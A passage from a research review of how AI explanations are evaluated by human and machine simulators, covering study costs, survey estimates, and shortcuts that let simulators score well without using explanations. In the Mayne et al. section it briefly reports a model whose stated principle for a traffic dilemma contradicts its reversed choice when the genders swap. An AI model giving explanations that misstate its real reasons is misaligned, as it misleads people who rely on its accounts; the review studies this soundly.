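### What the main studies covered

The table compares several studies with a test that used only machine simulators. Figures marked "about" are the number of people multiplied by the number of items each person answered.

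| Study | Participants | Predictions | Kinds of explanation | Datasets | Explained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | 1,250 | about 12,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 280 | about 14,000 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | 4,332 | 5 | 2 | 2, plus prototype models |
| Arora and colleagues | 173 | about 5,200 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
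| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 | about 24,000 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 631 | about 95,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel | over 1,900 | over 130,000 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Hong and Roth | 28 | 1,400 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mayne and colleagues | none | 1,260,000 | 1 | 7 | 18 |

Hase and Bansal's total is twice their 2,166 responses because participants answered each item before and after seeing explanations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked people about single units, not the outputs of whole networks.

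None of the human studies tested many explanation methods on many models. Yang and colleagues collected about 95,000 predictions, but all were about one classifier. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and dataset, with only about 217 responses for each.

The study by Colin and colleagues is the closest to the worked example. It also had 24 groups, with six methods and two comparison groups on each of three datasets, but each group had about 30 people instead of 110. At their figure of roughly $50 per group, the study would have cost about $1,200. With a correlation of 0.05, groups of that size can reliably detect a gain of about 10 points. That was enough to detect the gain from the best heat maps of huskies and wolves, but the study could easily have missed a 5-point gain.

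### The machine-run grid in human hours

Mayne and colleagues collected answers from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. A machine simulator predicted the answer to each changed input with and without the language model's explanation. One simulator therefore made

$$18 \times 7{,}000 \times 2 = 252{,}000$$

predictions. Five simulators did the whole task, which gives the total of 1.26 million in the table.

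One person would need 2,100 hours to make 252,000 predictions at 30 seconds each, slightly more than a year of full-time work. The predictions would fill 7,875 sessions of 32, which would cost $52,500 before exclusions at the rates in the worked example.

A human study could test all 18 models without repeating every prediction. With 110 people in each of 36 groups, or 3,960 people in total, it would cost about $29,300 and could detect a 5-point gain for each model, averaged over the seven datasets. To learn which datasets an explanation helps with, researchers would need to detect the same gain on each dataset separately. That would take seven times as many people (27,720) and cost about $205,000.

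### Which limit matters most

In studies with lay people, cost limits the number of explanation variants more than the number of models. Chen, Johnson and colleagues observe that most studies test only a few methods, often chosen because they are well known, and use default settings. Testing three settings for each of the five methods in the worked example would require 64 groups and cost about $52,000.

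Developers can create explanation variants much faster than anyone can test them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, quote Qi and colleagues' remark that simple changes to parameters can easily produce thousands of different explanations. Testing 1,000 variants on one dataset and one model, with 110 people per variant, would cost about $815,000.

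Recruitment matters more when participants must be experts. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, and cite a review by Gegenfurtner and colleagues in which most studies of experts had between five and ten participants. Even with a within-subject design and 32 predictions per person, a study with 14 experts could reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more, and a study with five could detect only gains of about 20 or more.

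Asking each expert more questions can partly make up for having few experts. If each of the 14 experts made 200 predictions, which would take 100 minutes, the study could detect a gain of about 5 points, provided that the explanation helped them all equally. If their gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more. To detect smaller gains, researchers would then need more experts, whatever their budget.

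Ethics review usually delays a study once, before it starts, rather than once for each group. One application can often cover many groups if they all follow the same procedure. Recruiting from a new population, such as patients, may require a separate review, but adding another group of lay participants often changes little.

For language models, the greatest difficulty may be that a study takes longer than a model stays in use. Hong and Roth's 2026 paper tested predictions of GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a provider withdraws a model, researchers can no longer collect its answers to new questions or its explanations. They can protect a study by saving all the outputs they need before recruiting anyone, or by using a model they can run themselves, but neither step makes the results apply to the model's successor.

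Some results may still apply after the model they came from is outdated. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people predicted how units would respond about equally well in nine image classifiers, so their conclusion does not depend on one network. But researchers can establish this only by testing several models, which makes a study slow and expensive. For comparing explanation methods in general, testing a few older models well is probably better than testing the newest one poorly. Old results are a weak substitute for testing a particular new model when the aim is to decide whether to trust its explanations.

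### How rarely explanation papers test with people

Surveys agree that most papers on explanations include no human test. Their estimates of the share that do include one range from less than 1% to more than 20%, mainly because the surveys count different things.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications. They found 18,254 papers from the previous decade with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 papers. After excluding 16 off-topic papers, they found that 128 had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

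The 0.7% is a minimum, because Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers. A paper could mention a human test only in its main text and not in the abstract. Their search phrases also left out "user study", one of the most common names for such a test. If 5% of the unchecked papers had tested with people, the overall share would be 5.6%, eight times the published figure. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Reading a random sample of the unchecked papers would show how large the error is.

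The total also includes papers that may not need a human test. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to discover how a natural system works, where experts can check the discovery directly. They believe such papers are a small minority.

Nauta and colleagues counted more narrowly and read every paper. They searched titles from 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020 and kept the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 22% included a user study and 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. Of the papers with a user study, 23% tested domain experts, which is about 5% of all 312. The share with user studies stayed near 20% throughout the period, while automatic evaluation became slightly more common.

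This estimate is better evidence of how developers test new methods, because it does not depend on the wording of abstracts and leaves out papers that only apply an existing method. It may be slightly low, since Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where some authors put their user studies. We can also infer little from it about work published elsewhere, because reviewers at major conferences may expect more evidence.

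Rong and colleagues state that about 20% of evaluations involve people, but they take that figure from an earlier review. Their own sample of 97 papers can't provide a third estimate because they selected only papers that contained a human test.

Only 25 of the 97 papers in their sample appear under objective understanding, the category for tests of what people have understood, which includes forward simulation. The others measured things such as trust, satisfaction or performance on a joint task. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 human tests only asked people whether a method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was clearly bad. Thirteen did not report how many people took part.

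## Cheaper substitutes for human predictions

To avoid the cost of human predictions, some researchers ask people for their opinion of an explanation, which takes a few seconds. Others have a program make the predictions instead. Either substitute is useful only if the explanations that score well on it would also score well in a human prediction test.

### Opinion ratings

In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its output, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. If the ratings measured usefulness, participants should have predicted more accurately after explanations they rated highly.

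Hase and Bansal tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a correct answer changes with the rating. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% interval). For income records, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. They therefore found no evidence that ratings predict correctness. The intervals still allow for a useful relationship, because five extra points of accuracy per step on the scale would be a large effect.

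An explanation's rating can rise without any improvement in prediction, because raters judge whether the reason for an output they have already seen sounds sensible, while predictions concern a different output. The "bittersweet" rule, for example, might seem clear and convincing, but it was no help with an altered review that lacked the word. Better wording or a more confident tone can also make an explanation more appealing without adding information about the model.

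Studies of self-explanations support the same conclusion. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, plausibility ratings barely correlated with precision, and in Hong and Roth's study, participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared cheaper tests with real decisions. Participants used an AI system's advice to judge the nutritional content of meals. Their trust in the system and their preferences did not predict how well they performed. Neither did results from a separate test in which people predicted the system's decisions from its explanations. When the aim is to improve decisions, prediction tests are therefore a substitute themselves, and using them assumes that explanations that help people predict the system also help them decide. Replacing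 prediction tests with ratings or machine simulators further assumes that those results track human predictions.

### Trained simulators and leaked answers

A machine simulator can do the same prediction task as a person. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to predict another model's answers to common-sense questions and its judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. They used it to score explanations written in ordinary language, which often give the answer away.

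They dealt with label leakage by measuring it. For each item, the simulator makes one prediction from the input alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. The score is the average of the simulatability gains in the two groups of items:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}}{2}$$

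Suppose 900 of 1,000 items leak. The explanation raises the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 98% on these items and lowers it from 70% to 60% on the other 100. The ordinary gain is 24.2 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only (28 − 10)/2 = 9 points because it weights the two groups equally.

Equal weighting stops an explanation method from scoring well just by restating answers, but it also makes the score less precise, because 100 items determine half of it. When there are only two possible labels, an explanation that does not lead the simulator to the right label leads it to the wrong one, so the non-leaking group consists entirely of misleading explanations. Leaks are also not always faults, since a good explanation of why a model classified a review as positive will usually suggest that the label was positive.

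Hase, Zhang and colleagues checked their choice of simulator in two experiments with people. One method they tested produced explanations that scored about as well as human-written ones.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained "student" models to imitate the explained model, which they called the teacher. One student learned from the teacher's outputs alone, and another also received explanations during training. To prevent leakage, neither student received explanations when predicting the teacher's outputs for new inputs. The researchers measured the value of the explanations as the difference in accuracy between the two students.

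This is close to Hase and Bansal's forward test, in which people also had to apply what they had learned to inputs without explanations. The differences between explanation methods were moderately to highly consistent across several kinds of student model. However, a student model learns from a highlighted word by adjusting its weights, while a person has to notice, interpret and remember the word. Agreement among student models therefore doesn't show that people would benefit from the same explanations.

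### Screening explanations before a human study

Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed a more limited role for machine simulators. Their method, SimEvals, is meant to help researchers choose which explanations to test with people. It has three steps:

1. Researchers build a dataset in which each example contains what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, along with the correct answer to the study's question.
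2. They train a machine-learning model, called the agent, on some of the examples. This corresponds to the training phase of a human study.
3. They test the agent on new examples. Its accuracy shows how much useful information the material contains.

Researchers repeat this for every candidate explanation and once without explanations. They can then drop candidates that don't help the agent.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. The first was forward simulation. The second was predicting whether a model's output would rise if one input feature increased. Examples for this task could come from different datasets and models, so the agent had to learn how to interpret explanations instead of memorising one model's behaviour. The third was determining whether a model's training data contained a systematic error, such as missing values filled in with the feature's average.

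They report that when the agents' accuracy differed clearly between two explanations, people's accuracy did too. The evidence includes their own human study, in which LIME clearly helped participants.

The evidence for forward simulation is weaker. Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared their results with Hase and Bansal's, whose wide confidence intervals are compatible with many different rankings. The tasks also differed, because the agent received an explanation of the input whose output it had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants did not. LIME's baseline and weights add up to an approximation of the model's output, so an agent can learn to estimate the output by adding them.

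SimEvals are more useful for rejecting explanations than for ranking them. If an explanation doesn't help a well-trained agent, it probably won't help people either, unless they have relevant knowledge that the agent lacks. People may still fail when the agent does well, because the agent can combine dozens of numbers without getting tired or confused. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy, and advise researchers to ignore small differences between agents.

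#### A comparison with fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested SimEvals against a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022). In that study, professional analysts reviewed online purchases for fraud. They saw 112 facts about each transaction and a model's estimate of the probability of fraud. In some conditions, they also saw the six facts that an explanation method ranked as most important. This was not a simulatability test, because the SimEvals agents and the analysts had to identify fraud, not predict the model's output.

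Performance was measured by the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost:

$$\text{percent dollar regret} = 1 - \frac{\text{realized revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}}$$

Each agent trained on 1,000 transactions and was tested on the 500 that analysts had reviewed in the same condition. Lower figures are better.

| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
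| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| None | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the agents nor the analysts did significantly better with any explanation than without one. Martin and colleagues count this as support for SimEvals and suggest that running them first could have helped the original researchers choose better explanations.

The agreement is weak evidence, because small samples can easily produce two null results. The averages also differ, with analysts losing least without an explanation and the agents losing least with TreeInterpreter. Both did worst with LIME, but each condition used different transactions, and the fraud model on its own also did worst on the LIME transactions. The agents' results follow the same order as the fraud model's, so they may reflect the difficulty of the transactions more than the effect of the explanations.

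Martin and colleagues also measured how well an agent's score separated the individual transactions that analysts called fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents scored 0.68 to 0.73. The fraud model's own estimates scored 0.70 to 0.73, so the trained agents predicted analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model did.

The simulation did make it easy to try another design. When Martin and colleagues removed the full transaction, leaving only the fraud estimate and the explanation, the TreeInterpreter agent's loss hardly changed (7.2%), while the LIME agent's rose to 15.2%. This suggests that analysts might be able to work from a much shorter display, which researchers could then test with people.

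### Language models as simulators

A language model can start from written instructions and read explanations in words, whereas a trained agent needs many examples for each new task. Researchers give the language model the material a participant would see and ask it for a prediction.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark that covers twelve safety-related topics, including ethical reasoning and the behaviour of advanced AI. The test questions differ systematically from the examples used for learning, which makes it harder to succeed by copying earlier answers. Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, including self-explanations and feature attributions. Averaged over all topics, none helped the simulator more than seeing the examples without explanations. The researchers present the benchmark as a complement to human studies, not a replacement.

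*ConSim* tests explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers label with words. In a model that sorts biographies by profession, one concept might be labeled "dentistry, teeth". The simulator sees 20 texts with the explained model's outputs and predicts the outputs for 20 more. The explained model is wrong on half of the texts. In some versions, the simulator also learns which concepts matter for each possible output. Three ways of finding concepts, including sparse autoencoders, ranked above the others, and two older techniques did worse than no explanation.

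#### What machines make possible

A machine-run study can cover many combinations of models and data. Mayne and colleagues crossed 18 explained models with seven datasets and five simulators. One dataset consisted of choices between two groups of people in a traffic accident.

Explanations helped the simulators predict all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain was between 11% and 37%. The normalized gain also varied by dataset, from 6% for the traffic dilemmas to 43% for diabetes records, so a study limited to one dataset could have overstated or understated the benefit.

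The study was also large enough to look for rare failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model being explained, an explanation was "highly misleading", meaning all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

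Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question many times to see how much inconsistent answers limited the gains. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer would have reached a normalized gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

Besides scale, machine simulators let other researchers repeat a study exactly if they have the same prompts, settings and model, which is impossible with human participants because they can't be returned to their original state. Each prediction can also start from a blank conversation, so the simulator can answer an item with and without the explanation, in either order, and avoid the practice and carry-over effects of human studies.

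When a model replaces human participants, researchers also control what appears in the prompt, and they avoid the risk that bored participants will skip the instructions or that participants will ask a chatbot for help. However, researchers don't control what the model learned in training, which is a serious problem.

#### What the gain measures

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information that only that model could provide. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models.

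The paper concludes that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because the original explanations did better than the replacements in all five families. But the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit apparently came from reasons another model could also have given for the same answer. This may be because the models weigh medical or financial facts in similar ways.

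*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with questions about Wikipedia passages. With GPT-5 mini as the simulator, Llama 3's chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24 percentage points for Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18 for two other models' answers. The shared information behind most of this gain is still useful for predicting a model's answers, but it is little help in learning what distinguishes one model from another.

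The same experiment also shows that two machine simulators can give different results. GPT-5 mini's predictions improved by 10 to 17 points when a plain template quoted the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer. With a student trained in the way Pruthi and colleagues proposed, only chains of thought helped consistently. For the attributions, the two tests' rankings were weakly or even negatively correlated. Each correlation was based on only six data points, from three models and two overlapping ways of scoring answers, so the exact values mean little. Still, an explanation that helps a simulator while it is in the prompt may not give a student any lasting benefit.

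### Do machines gain as much as people?

Hong and Roth gave people and language models the same kind of test. Across the full experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the weaker machine simulator, and by about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. On a subset of the questions, explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the machines could decline to answer, which counted as a wrong answer, and people could not. The table shows the machines' results for GPT-4's explanations, the kind people also saw. The figures are averages calculated from Hong and Roth's detailed results.

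| Simulator | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, without explanation | 53% | 84% | 44% |
| Weaker, with explanation | 84% | 86% | 74% |
| Stronger, without explanation | 65% | 84% | 55% |
| Stronger, with explanation | 82% | 87% | 72% |

Explanations mainly made the simulators answer more often. The answers they gave were only 2 or 3 points more accurate. If unanswered questions were scored as coin tosses, explanations would raise the weaker simulator's accuracy from about 68% to 82% and the stronger one's from about 72% to 81%. These gains, about 15 and 9 points, are roughly half of the main ones reported. They might be smaller still if the simulators could have done better than chance on the questions they left unanswered.

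Even the adjusted gains are larger than the 2-point gain for people. The human estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true difference between people and the stronger machine could be small. People also answered only a sample of the questions. The results suggest that the explanations helped the machines more than they helped people, but do not show how much more.

#### Agreement on individual questions

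Hong and Roth also compared the simulators' predictions with people's on each question. The weaker simulator gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger simulator agreed with people about 57% of the time in both cases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on yes-or-no questions.

Some agreement is inevitable when both sides are often right. With explanations, people were right 63% of the time, and the weaker simulator would have been right about 82% of the time after the coin-toss adjustment. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on

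$$0.63 \times 0.82 + 0.37 \times 0.18 \approx 0.58$$

or 58% of questions. The observed 59% is almost the same. This rough calculation assumes that the simulator did as well on the human subset as on the full set, but it gives no sign that the machine made the same mistakes as people.

Agreement also depended on the kind of question. With explanations, the weaker simulator matched people on 82% of the questions that added a relevant fact, but on only 30% of those that reversed an assumption. People had done badly on the reversed questions even before they saw explanations. If a simulator answers such questions differently from people, researchers cannot use it to find where people will go wrong.

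### More favourable comparisons

Machine simulators can reproduce a study's conclusions even when they don't match individual answers. De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a human study of two kinds of explanation, using seven language models as participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they agreed with the human results depended on the model and on whether it had access to earlier items. A researcher without human results for comparison would not know which model or settings to trust.

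The most convincing success is on a narrower task, the two-image test of single units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the people in this test with a program that compares each new image with the reference images. Its scores correlated well with existing human results, and a new experiment with people confirmed that it could predict which units they would find easy. They then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models.

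This task is well suited to automation because people seem to solve it mostly by comparing pictures, which a measure of image similarity can imitate. Earlier studies had also collected human responses for hundreds of units, providing plenty of data to check the program against. Neither condition holds for most tests of language models, where participants combine an explanation with what they know about the subject and the model.

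### Simulators that ignore the explanation

*ConSim*'s lead author, Antonin Poché, and other colleagues later reported two serious problems with this kind of test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the earlier experiments with other datasets, other models to explain, and four language models as simulators. They tested feature attributions and written reasons as well as concept explanations.

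When the simulators could see the labels, they often just classified the texts themselves. On several datasets, they matched the explained model more than 70% of the time after seeing only the task and the label names. Always giving the true label would have scored only 50%, so to reach 70% a simulator had to match at least 40% of the explained model's mistakes without having seen any of its outputs. Language models may share such mistakes because the same texts are hard for them to classify.

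Explanations had little effect on this behaviour. With three of the four simulators, concept explanations usually raised the score by one to three points. With the fourth, Llama 3.1, every kind of explanation lowered the average score. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label almost every time, so they matched the explained model on only about half of the texts.

A poor explanation could score as well as a sensible one. For a model that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods averaged 71.2% on this task.

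Poché and colleagues also explicitly told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even when the simulator disagreed with them. This instruction generally lowered its scores. They caution that their results do not prove simulators ignore explanations altogether. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could rely less on its own classification.

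#### Hiding the labels

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the labels with names such as "Class 0", so that the simulator has to work out what each class means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the original label, such as "surgeon" for a text the model assigns to Class 0.

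This explanation contains no information about how the model chooses between surgeons and physicians, but it beat every other concept method. On average, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the labels were visible, it had almost no effect. An explanation can therefore score well in the hidden-label test just by helping the simulator decode the labels.

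Removing the label names from explanations would not solve the problem, because "operating theatre" identifies a surgeon almost as well as "surgeon" does.

#### Remedies

Poché and colleagues make several recommendations:

- Include more of the explained model's mistakes, since these show best whether the simulator has learned anything specific to the model.
- Test an explanation that only names the label, and compare real methods with it.
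- Use several simulators, prefer more capable ones and report the results for each separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot solve from its training.

These steps make misleading results easier to spot, but some have limits. Even if a real method scores below the label-naming explanation, most of its score may still come from leakage. Using several simulators helps less if they share tendencies, and three of the four in this study agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one simulator, but not that people would make the same predictions.

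More capable simulators might make better use of explanations. None of those tested had more than 15 billion parameters, and Poché and colleagues did not let them reason before answering. But greater ability alone would not make a simulator a better substitute for human participants, because it may also be better at solving the task without help and may understand explanations that are too complicated for people.

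Researchers also cannot correct machine scores by a fixed amount, because the error can go in either direction. In Hong and Roth's study, the machines gained more from explanations than people did. But a simulator that already makes the same mistakes as the explained model has less to learn from an explanation, so it may gain less than a person would.

A human test of a few conditions can show whether a machine ranking holds for a particular task. It should include at least one explanation that the machine rejected, to check whether the screening discarded something useful to people. With 110 people per group and the costs assumed earlier, testing 20 explanations and a control group would cost about $17,100. Testing the machine's top two, one it rejected and a control group would cost about $3,300.
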